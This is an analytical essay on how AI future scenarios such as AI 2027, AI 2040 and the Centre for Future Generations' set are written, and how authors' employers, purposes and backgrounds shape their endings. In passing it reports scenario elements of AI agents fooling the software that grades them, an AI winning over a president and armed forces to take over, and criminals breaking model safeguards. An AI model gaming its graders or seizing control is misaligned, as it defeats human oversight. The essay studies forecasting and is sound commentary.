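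Altman says that people need to solve alignment and should then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, but he doesn't describe what would happen if they failed. In 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023, he and Amodei both signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

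A good outcome in these three essays never requires the author's own company to stop developing more powerful AI. In AI 2040, all the leading companies have to publish their research and accept a limit on how capable their systems can be. An employer's interests seem most likely to matter on this point, but the difference could have another cause. Kokotajlo chose to leave a laboratory, while Altman and Amodei chose to lead one, so their beliefs may have determined their jobs as much as the reverse.

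Someone who works for an AI lab can still write a grim ending. Paul Christiano was at OpenAI when he published *What Failure Looks Like* in March 2019. But he was a researcher, not the head of the company, and OpenAI did not yet have a major commercial product.

### The argument over commercial interest

Critics say the heads of AI laboratories gain from the futures they describe. A company that promises cures and abundance can attract customers, investors and political support. If it also persuades governments that nobody can stop AI, those governments have less reason to stop the company. The AI Futures Project offers a less cynical explanation in the introduction to AI 2040. It guesses that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand the danger and carry on, "perhaps because they think they are the lesser evil".

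The project still expects the leading companies to oppose Plan A. It predicts that they will find reasons why a different strategy, which also lets them keep gaining power, is best for humanity. This prediction is hard to test because a company with a good argument against the plan would look much the same as one with an excuse.

One reply is that saying your product might cause a catastrophe doesn't obviously help you sell it. It could frighten customers and encourage governments to write stricter laws. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists AI companies among those who might seize power, and admits that this is awkward for him to say as the head of one. He had also co-written a paper on AI accidents in 2016, while at Google, before he had an AI company to promote.

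Grba argues that warnings still advertise the technology's power. They may also attract researchers who care about safety and make the company look like the responsible choice. Strict rules may cost small rivals more than large companies. These benefits are plausible, but a company would have to weigh them against the risk that governments take the warnings seriously.

Something like this happened in July 2026. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI development and coordinate to do so. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had basically endorsed it. A company gives up little by supporting such a power until a government uses it, so the endorsement is only modest evidence that the companies would accept a slowdown.

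An author's interests affect what readers can learn from an ending. Suppose, for example, that a reader thinks an author is equally likely to be an optimist or a pessimist about AI.

| Author | Chance of a hopeful essay if an optimist | Chance of a hopeful essay if a pessimist | Reader's belief after a hopeful essay | Reader's belief after a grim essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent writer | 80% | 20% | 80% an optimist | 80% a pessimist |
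| Head of an AI company | 95% | 80% | 54% an optimist | 80% a pessimist |

Readers can learn almost nothing about the company head's view of risk from a hopeful essay, because she would probably have written one whatever she believed. They can learn much more from a grim essay. But if critics such as Grba are right that frightening stories also help the industry, a grim essay is weaker evidence, because she would be more likely to write one even if she were optimistic. The main dispute is therefore whether warnings help or hurt the companies that issue them, and nobody seems to have measured that.

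### How a matrix replaces one author's guess

Institutions often want to prepare for several futures, so they need a way to choose them. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has published an unusually full account of its method, morphological analysis, and says the British government used the same approach for its own scenarios.

| Step | What CFG did | Where the staff's judgment came in |
|---|---|---|
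| List | Named 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI | Deciding which decisions matter |
| Select | Kept nine that seemed fairly independent of each other | Deciding what causes what |
| Combine | Treated each as a yes-or-no question, giving 512 combinations | Setting the threshold for a yes |
| Discard | Removed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant combinations | Deciding what is plausible or relevant |
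| Group | Sorted the rest into about ten types of future | Deciding which differences matter |
| Write | Produced five scenarios with two endings each | Choosing the events that separate the endings |

The nine questions include whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold, whether one developer is a year ahead of the rest, and whether at least 20 countries and regions sign a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models. The staff did not make public backlash a separate question because they saw it mainly as a cause of other changes, such as an agreement. They left out job losses because they saw them mostly as a result of more capable AI. Both can still appear in the stories, but neither helped determine which combinations the staff considered.

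CFG gives four examples of combinations it discarded:

- AI doesn't automate AI research, and nobody finds a reliable way to align very capable AI.
- One developer has a clear lead and the American lead over China is narrow, but there is no international agreement.
- Powerful AI models are available for anyone to download, but there is no large-scale misuse.
- The United States and China enter an AI arms race although AI hasn't automated AI research.

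These rules alone remove more than half the possibilities. The first and last rules, which concern automated research, together leave five of the eight combinations of research, alignment and rivalry. The rule about leads and agreements leaves seven of eight combinations, and the rule about downloadable models leaves three of four. Both answers remain possible for the ninth question, whether AI agents become economically useful. That leaves 5 × 7 × 3 × 2, or 210, of the original 512 combinations.

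Some of these rules are almost matters of logic, but others depend on beliefs about the world. The staff removed the first combination because they thought misalignment would be less dangerous if AI never automated research. Someone who feared a slow loss of control to weaker but widely used systems would have kept it. The staff also assumed that governments wouldn't start an AI arms race without the rapid gains that automated research could bring. But two governments might race over military AI simply because each feared the other.

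CFG recognises that people judge plausibility differently. It tried to limit this through structured internal discussions and by asking outside experts to look for futures it had missed. Those steps can expose one person's blind spot, but not one the whole group shares.

### Five scenarios and ten endings

CFG places its five scenarios on two axes, the speed of AI progress and the dominance of a few developers. Each axis has two positions, so combining them would give only four scenarios. The axes mainly help readers compare scenarios that CFG's staff had already developed through the longer process. CFG warns that the two dimensions aren't precisely defined and that each scenario's position is approximate.

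Each story splits again into different endings. In "Plateau", from the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, companies run short of high-quality data, and AI agents learn to fool the software that grades them. In 2027 the leading company tries one last training run, with five times as much computing power as any public model. In the ending called "A bright winter", the run disappoints, investors lose interest, and society has time to adapt to useful but limited tools.

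In the other ending, "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. A rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, with safeguards against misuse. A research group breaks the safeguards in December 2027, and criminals use altered versions to attack companies and local governments. By 2029, better defences have restored some order, but people trust each other less. One technical result decides whether the future is fairly pleasant or dangerous, much as a committee vote does in AI 2027.

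In "Plateau", AI progress has slowed by the end of 2026, whereas in reality AI sped up its own development that year. This mismatch would count against a scenario meant as a best guess, but not against one meant to explore a possibility.

A set of scenarios can still contain a forecast that applies to all of them. CFG says "there is no business-as-usual scenario", because even wide use of existing AI would change work and culture. Its scenarios allow for AI that disappoints, but not for AI that makes little difference. All ten endings rest on this belief, so readers can't discover it by comparing them.

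### How an institution's job shapes its endings

The original British scenarios vary five things: how capable AI is, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. In one scenario AI disappoints, and in another it is highly capable but hard to control. Civil servants use the scenarios to test policies, so the set would be of little use if the same policy suited every future. An optimist and a pessimist who took this job seriously would both include good and bad outcomes.

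CIGI's Canadian scenarios range from a stall in AI progress to a rogue superintelligence. The authors wrote them for national security officials, whose job is to prepare for threats, so any shortage of cheerful endings would be due more to the audience than to what the authors expect.

RAND's eight scenarios differ in how centralised the development of AGI is and which countries gain power from it. Because the second variable is itself an outcome, the authors guaranteed a range of endings before they wrote the stories. They also made national power the main measure of success. An economist describing the same world might end with wages, and an AI safety researcher might end with whether humans were still in control.

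In its Day After AGI exercises, RAND leaves more of the story to the players. They play senior American national security officials responding to an AI crisis RAND has designed. The exercises can show which decisions would be difficult and which powers the government lacks, but like the AI 2027 games, they can't show how likely such a crisis is.

An institution's location also affects the ending, because each group gives its own audience something to do. CFG, based in Brussels, warns that the concentration of AI power threatens the EU's sovereignty in particular, and in "Plateau" Europe starts to catch up when American investment stalls. In AI 2040, the American president makes the decisive choice.

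### What follows purpose and what follows belief

When the AI Futures Project wrote a scenario for a different purpose, it changed the American government's choices in the story, the year superintelligence arrives and the ending. It kept its views about what would happen if the race continued, how quickly advanced AI would transform the economy and how easily a small group could seize power. Similarly, Amodei's two essays differ in mood, but in both he expects very powerful AI within a few years and thinks that people can steer it without halting it.

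When an institution publishes a set of scenarios, the set's purpose explains the number of endings and the mix of good and bad ones. The staff's beliefs have more influence on which futures they discard and which assumptions the remaining ones share. CFG's claim that every future will be disruptive is therefore better evidence of what its staff believe than the ending of any one of its scenarios.

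An employer's influence is hard to separate from the author's own beliefs, because people choose employers partly for those beliefs. The best evidence would come from scenarios that the same person wrote before, during and after working at an AI laboratory. Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* before he joined OpenAI and *AI 2027* after he left, but the sample includes nothing from his time there.

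## Who is missing, and what they write when asked

The 19 AI scenarios in the sample all come from North America or Europe, and none of their writers works for a union, school or hospital. Other people write about the future of AI mostly when a researcher or contest organiser asks them to. Whoever asks has usually decided beforehand whether the story should be hopeful or grim, so these stories can show which subjects people care about but rarely which ending they expect.

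### How good the evidence of absence is

The best published figures on who is missing concern women. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes about 125 people who do alignment research. Men outnumbered women by about nine to one, compared with two to one in the effective altruism movement. Part of the imbalance comes from the fields that supply the researchers, since about 80% of software engineers and physicists are men.

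A ratio like that makes all-male teams common. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page for AI 2027 lists five staff, all men. If 10% of candidates are women and a project picks five people at random, the chance that all five are men is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If a third of the candidates are women, the chance falls to 13%. This team's make-up is therefore roughly what we would expect given the field.

The imbalance could affect endings, because women in the survey were less keen than men on controlling AI and keener on coexisting with it. But with nine men for every woman, the 125 people surveyed included only about a dozen women, too few to be sure of the difference. Women seem less scarce in AI governance, the work closest to scenario writing. Among 719 people who applied to two rounds of the MATS training programme in 2024 and gave their gender, it was the research interest that skewed most towards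 women.

The sample includes only works in English, so it probably understates how many scenario authors live outside a few rich countries. Still, many Indian, Nigerian and Kenyan authors publish in English, and none of the 19 works comes from those countries.

Economics is now better represented than history among scenario authors. Sarma and colleagues complain that forecasters rely on a narrow set of methods and disciplines. They want to bring in econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and people who study complex systems. They care less about consensus than about learning whether experts disagree over facts, theories or values. Economists, with Anton Korinek as lead author, have since published a set of scenarios with the Anthropic Institute. Korinek also reviewed a draft of AI 2027. No historian of technology has written anything in the sample.

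Almost no researchers who study the present harms of AI, such as discrimination and surveillance, write scenarios either. Narayanan and Kapoor, who have written at length about AI products that don't work, are the nearest to an exception. Some people in this field dislike scenario writing itself. Emily Bender, who thinks AI 2027 took its setting from earlier writers, seems unlikely to want to write a rival story with the same setting.

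Nobody seems to have published figures on how many scenario authors are workers, teachers, clinicians or officials who run public services. The only evidence that these groups are missing is the list of authors, and there are exceptions. Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist, though the team credits him with "the fun parts of the text", not the forecast. British officials wrote one set of scenarios and Canadian security officials helped with another, but a science adviser to ministers knows different things from someone who runs a benefits office.

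There is little sign that AI 2027's reviewers or the players in its tabletop exercises made up for the kinds of people missing among its authors. The AI Futures Project thanks about 80 reviewers by name but doesn't give their jobs. It says the players included congressional staffers, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

People who expect little change are harder to count, because they may not want to publish their opinions. Even people in AI safety misjudge how common such views are. In early 2024, most alignment researchers surveyed by Berg and colleagues did not expect AGI within five years, but wrongly thought their colleagues did. People who think they are in a small minority may be less willing to write a story set in 2045.

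Some sceptics prefer betting to writing a scenario. A bet takes a few minutes, while a scenario takes weeks or years. Kokotajlo and colleagues invited people to bet against AI 2027 and received many offers. Diego Basch, for example, bet $100 that AI would not reach the story's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. "Plateau", the story of stalled AI in CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, is exploratory, so it doesn't show that anyone at CFG expects little change.

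### Where outsiders could challenge a scenario

Economists could question how quickly AI speeds up research and spreads through the economy. The AI 2027 team estimated that people without AI's help would need about a hundred years to reach superintelligence, but in the story it takes about one. The software entrepreneur Steve Newman objected that this requires every part of the process to go about 250 times faster. He was applying Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job you can't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If 1% of the work stays at its old pace, the whole job can never go more than 100 times faster.

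Ryan Greenblatt, who later co-wrote AI 2040, replied that an AI better than the best human researchers can do every task they can, so no slow human tasks remain. He accepted that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still be a serious bottleneck. That leaves an empirical question about how much more research gets done with the same equipment when the researchers are better, and economists who study productivity have experience with such questions.

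They could also test whether investors would keep funding AI companies. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argued that companies need successful products to justify ever larger investments. Kokotajlo and colleagues answered that private demonstrations would satisfy investors for the year or so that the intelligence explosion takes, and noted that investors had valued the start-up Safe Superintelligence at $30 billion before it made a product. A historian of technology could compare this with railways and telecoms, where investors also funded years of construction based on promises, then stopped abruptly.

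Some economic objections are small. Azeem Azhar, a technology and business writer, calculated that American tariffs could add 15–17% to the cost of a leading data centre. The team pointed out that the computing used to train the largest AI grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 17% rise in cost would cause a delay of about six weeks.

Officials who run public services could question how readily the government adopts AI in the race ending, where AI systems spread through government because they are so capable. Someone who has replaced the computers in a tax office would ask who signs the contract, how the new system reads the old records and what happens when a court overturns one of its decisions. Settling any of these questions could delay adoption by months or years. The delay might not prevent a takeover, since an AI that had won over the president and the armed forces might not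 need the tax office.

Such officials would also have views on how predictable governments are. Max Harms criticised the team for expecting the Trump administration to have a basically sane AI policy. The team accepted that the administration's policies varied wildly in quality, but cited its decision to stop China from buying Nvidia's H20 chips as a sign that it sometimes took good advice on AI. The administration reversed that decision within months.

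A union organiser might look for the moment when a strike would work, which in AI 2027 is probably 2028. Lifland told AXRP that the AI first directs people to build things, and robots take over later. Until then, it depends on electricians, construction crews and factory workers, any of whom could refuse to work or set conditions. In the story, the American and Chinese governments each fear falling behind, so they create special zones where the robot economy can operate without restrictions. Governments in that position might well try to break a strike. Whether they would succeed depends on labour law, public sympathy and how long workers can go without pay, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of any of these.

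The team predicted that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll, partly because such polls are hard to move. Climate change had scored 1% the month before. The forecast may be right, but a strike needs only the people at a particular site to stop work, not 4% of the public.

### Writing that nobody calls a scenario

Some of the people who seem to be missing write many scenarios but call them something else. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 papers from the past decade in which researchers used stories to explore new technologies. Twenty-one were mainly about AI. Thirty-three of the 59 called the method "speculative design" and only two called it "scenario writing", so a search for AI scenarios would miss most of them.

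People with no professional background in the technology wrote all the stories in 20% of the papers and shared the writing with experts in another 27%. Some of these non-experts belong to groups that hardly appear in the sample of 19 works. In one project, Himba people in Namibia and Angola walked through their communities and discussed what technology might help them. In another, Amazigh villagers in Morocco worked with storyboards because many of them could not read. Young Black adults, blind people and refugees took part in other projects.

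These projects usually ask what a community wants from a technology rather than what will happen to humanity, so few of them would count as AI scenarios even under a broad definition. Participants also had less control than the word "participatory" suggests. Barnett and colleagues judged that participants were full partners in only five of the 59 papers. In 21, the researchers only consulted them, and experts wrote every story in 19 of those.

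Sceptical economists have written arguments instead of stories. Open Philanthropy gave a first prize of $50,000 in its AI Worldviews Contest to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow for an argument based on interest rates. If investors expected that AI would soon either make everyone rich or kill them, they would have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest. Long-term interest rates were low after inflation, so the three concluded that investors expected neither outcome within 30 years. Their essay challenges the dates in most AI scenarios, but it has no plot or ending, so a reader comparing endings would never come across it.

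Fiction contests have drawn entries from a wider range of people. The Future of Life Institute offered $100,000 in prizes for visions of a plausible and "aspirational" future in which people live alongside AGI. The contest received about 150 entries and named 20 finalists, according to *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest*. One finalist, a Kenyan team, imagined "digital nations" replacing today's political divisions. Another entry, which included a four-page comic, described a left-wing utopia in which citizens take turns governing, chosen by lot, and AI lets people talk to animals.

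The institute also helped run a contest for television scripts. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* describes a winning script about a town where AI serves all residents equally until a murder unsettles them, and another in which AI advisers draw on Indigenous knowledge. The article quotes Nina Beguš, who studies AI and literature at Berkeley, as saying that responsibility for these technologies is "too big for the technologists to bear it alone".

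Insiders can still win a contest that is open to everyone. *AI Fables Writing Contest Winners* reports 33 to 40 entries from people with every mix of experience in fiction and AI. The first prize of $1,500 went to Richard Ngo, who reviewed AI 2027 and later criticised AI 2040.

### Three groups write about AI and the news

*Anticipating Impacts*, a 2023 study by Kieslich and colleagues, is the closest thing to a test of whether different people write different futures. The researchers collected stories about generative AI and the news from three groups of Europeans: 52 news consumers, 52 content creators who had worked in journalism, marketing or creative writing, and 52 technology developers who worked in information technology. They recruited all three groups through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In an early trial, the flat fee of £11 attracted disproportionately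 many people from poorer countries, so the researchers sorted EU countries into three salary bands and recruited about equally from each.

Participants read a short briefing on what generative AI can and can't do. They then wrote a story of about 300 words, set five years ahead in their own society, about how the technology could harm the news. The best 10% earned an extra £2. Afterwards, participants suggested remedies and said whether a legal duty to label AI-generated content would change their story.

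The groups' instructions differed only in whom to write about. The researchers told consumers to write about a consumer, creators about a creator and developers about a developer, because people in a trial had trouble imagining characters unlike themselves.

The researchers discarded stories that were off topic or showed at least two of four signs that the participant had used AI: a score of at least 50% from an AI detector, less than 20 minutes spent writing, less than two minutes spent on the instructions, and prose that read like ChatGPT's.

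| | News consumers | Content creators | Technology developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories submitted | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Off topic | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Probably written with AI | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Stories analysed | 35 | 41 | 43 |
| Harms the group stressed | Personal well-being, loss of trust in news | Many kinds of damage to journalism | Security |
| Remedies the group stressed | – | Copyright protection | Technical fixes, working with journalists |
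| Thought labelling would be highly effective | 39% | 34% | 44% |
| Thought labelling would not work | 15% | 29% | 18% |

To find themes, two of the researchers separately read 30 stories, ten from each group, and agreed on a list of categories. One of them then coded the other 89, adding categories as new ideas came up, and the whole team reviewed the results. The final list had ten broad themes and 50 specific harms.

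Fake news, job losses and a more divided society were common fears in all three groups, and nearly every story included some loss of quality in the news. Consumers wrote more about addiction, harassment and depression. Creators described in the most detail what could go wrong in journalism, including the blurring of news and advertising. Developers wrote more about security, and only they described people losing control of AI, though few did so. Nationality also seems to have mattered, since some Polish participants connected AI disinformation with Russia's war on Ukraine.

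These differences are plausible, but the instruction about characters could have produced many of them. A person who has to write about a news consumer will naturally describe what happens to news consumers, whatever her own job. The researchers could have separated the effect of the character from that of the writer's group by assigning characters at random. The study also can't show whether one group was more hopeful than another, because everyone had to write about harm.

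The answers about labelling are easier to compare because everyone was asked the same question. Creators were the most doubtful, with 11 of 38 saying they thought labels would not work, compared with 12 of 72 in the other two groups combined. If the groups held the same view, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 13% of the time. The difference could be real, but the study is too small to establish that.

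### When the public can choose the ending

In a follow-up, *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) recruited 135 Americans to write a story about the future impact of personal chatbots, whether good or bad. They dropped 15 people who wrote about something else and contacted 16 whose stories looked machine-written. Of those 16, 14 withdrew without arguing, which left 106 stories.

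| | Effects on individuals | Effects on society |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable | 47 stories (44%) | 5 stories (5%) |
| Undesirable | 40 stories (38%) | 26 stories (25%) |

Some stories contained more than one kind of effect. Participants were fairly evenly divided about effects on individual lives. They imagined chatbots that comfort lonely people, help shy people to date or save hours at work, but also ones that leave their users isolated and unable to think for themselves. For society as a whole, harms outnumbered benefits by about five to one. Participants described mass unemployment, a few companies with too much power, and voters who no longer know what to believe.

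This contrast may matter for AI scenarios because they describe what happens to society. A person who expects AI to improve her own life might still write a grim scenario because she feels worse about society's future than her own. However, none of the categories of harm in the chatbot stories covers human extinction or an AI takeover. This is only weak evidence that the public doesn't expect such endings, since the subject of personal chatbots may not have brought them to mind.

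Kieslich and colleagues also tested whether nine author characteristics predicted the content: gender, race, age, education, income, experience of discrimination, interest in AI, attention to AI news and use of chatbots. They analyzed desirable and undesirable effects separately. The only statistically significant link was that white participants described undesirable effects more often than others did (59% versus 44%).

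That link may well be a fluke. If the 18 tests are independent and no real links exist, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95^18, or about 60%. The researchers call the analysis exploratory because the sample was small. A small sample can also hide a real link, so interest in AI may still be related to the tone of the story even though no clear link was found.

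In the team's later work, members of the public read stories instead of writing them. For *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos had a language model write 300-word stories, set in America in 2029, about specific harms from AI in the media, and instructed it to leave the harms unresolved. They used the stories to explore whether a rule in the EU's AI Act might help. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), members of the public used similar stories as a starting point for suggesting policies. This is an easy way to get people's views on problems that someone else has chosen, but it doesn't let them choose the problems themselves.

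### Whoever sets the task often sets the mood

Other researchers have asked for hopeful stories and received them. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) asked online safety workers to spend about 15 minutes on an optimistic story, set two years ahead, in which AI reduces harm in their field. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a workshop where participants from different sectors and backgrounds worked in groups of seven to nine to imagine desirable futures ten years ahead.

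| Writers | Subject | Outlook the organisers asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Europeans in three roles | AI and the news | Harmful |
| American public | Personal chatbots | Either |
| Online safety workers | AI in their own field | Optimistic |
| Mixed workshop groups | Openness in AI | Desirable |
| Worldbuilding contest entrants | Life alongside AGI | Aspirational |

Only the chatbot study let people decide for themselves whether to write about benefits or harm, and its subject was much narrower than an AI scenario's. In the other projects, the organisers made that choice. A regulator looking for risks needs stories about harm, and the Future of Life Institute wanted an alternative to the *Terminator* films. These projects therefore don't show that European news readers are pessimists or that Kenyan worldbuilders are optimists.

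### The bounty for alternatives to AI 2027

The AI 2027 team asked for whole scenarios and set no condition on the ending. The AI Futures Project promised anyone $2,500 for writing a high-quality alternative, $100 for finding an error, and at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast.

It named three earlier works that would have met its standard: Joshua Clymer's takeover story, Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future*, and Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan*. Clymer and Laine had done AI safety research, and Hammond, a policy writer, was one of AI 2027's reviewers. A nurse or a union official who read these examples might reasonably have concluded that the team wanted something she couldn't write.

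Lifland told AXRP that the entries "weren't as exciting as we'd hoped". We don't know how many entrants were outsiders, so we can't infer much from this about what outsiders would write.

One alternative the team discussed publicly was *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, by a writer called Yitzi. In it, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests slow the growth of computing power and delay the intelligence explosion until the 2030s. Yitzi changed the economics and politics of the team's story but largely kept its assumptions about the technology.

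Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that this could happen. They gave the example of three shocks that each have a 30% chance. At least one of them will probably happen, even though the team's method leaves each of them out. If the shocks are independent, the possibilities look like this:

| Number of shocks | Probability |
|---|---|
| None, as in AI 2027 | 34% |
| Exactly one | 44% |
| Exactly two | 19% |
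| All three, as in Yitzi's story | 3% |

A future with exactly one shock is therefore more likely than either story. But an author has to choose which shock to include, and each specific version has only a 15% chance, so a story with no shocks is still the most likely single story. The 3% is probably too low, because a war over Taiwan could easily cause a market crash and protests too. Even so, the exchange shows how someone can change a scenario substantially without making any new claim about how AI works.

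### Whether outsiders know enough

One objection to a wider author pool is that outsiders would get the technology wrong, and the news study offers some support for this. Of the consumers' 52 stories, 12 (23%) were off topic, compared with 8% of the creators' and 8% of the developers'. No participant mentioned AI's environmental impact, which experts often list among its harms. Some participants proposed a complete ban on generative AI, which Kieslich and colleagues thought might conflict with freedom of expression.

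Technical knowledge would not have prevented all of these mistakes. The developers also overlooked the environment, probably because the instructions focused everyone on the news. The problem with a ban was legal, so a lawyer would have been more likely to spot it than a programmer. About three-quarters of the consumers stayed on topic after reading only a short briefing.

Outsiders can also reply that an AI scenario is mostly about society. The two endings of AI 2027 depend on a leaked memo, a committee vote, a treaty and the decisions of two governments. Expertise in machine learning does little to help predict how frightened officials will vote. This reply works less well for misalignment, because the same vote leads to different endings depending on whether the AI shares its developers' goals. Outsiders have to rely on specialists for that premise, and the specialists disagree about it.

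It would be sensible for specialists to set the technical premises and for other people to write what follows. The AI 2027 exercises already work somewhat like this. They start in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The team chose this point because it regards it as the last at which its scenario is "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The players then decide what governments and companies do. In some games governments let the leading company take charge, in others China invades Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a world war. It would be fairly easy to run some of these exercises with hospital managers, union officials and economists and compare the results.

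Written scenarios would allow a stricter test. Every participant would get the same technical premises and choose their own ending, and the people who classified the endings would not know who had written them. If half of AI safety researchers but only 30% of outsiders ended their stories with humans losing control, a study would need about 90 authors from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly twice as many per group as the news study had. Paying 180 authors £11 each would cost about £2,000, though AI safety researchers might want more.
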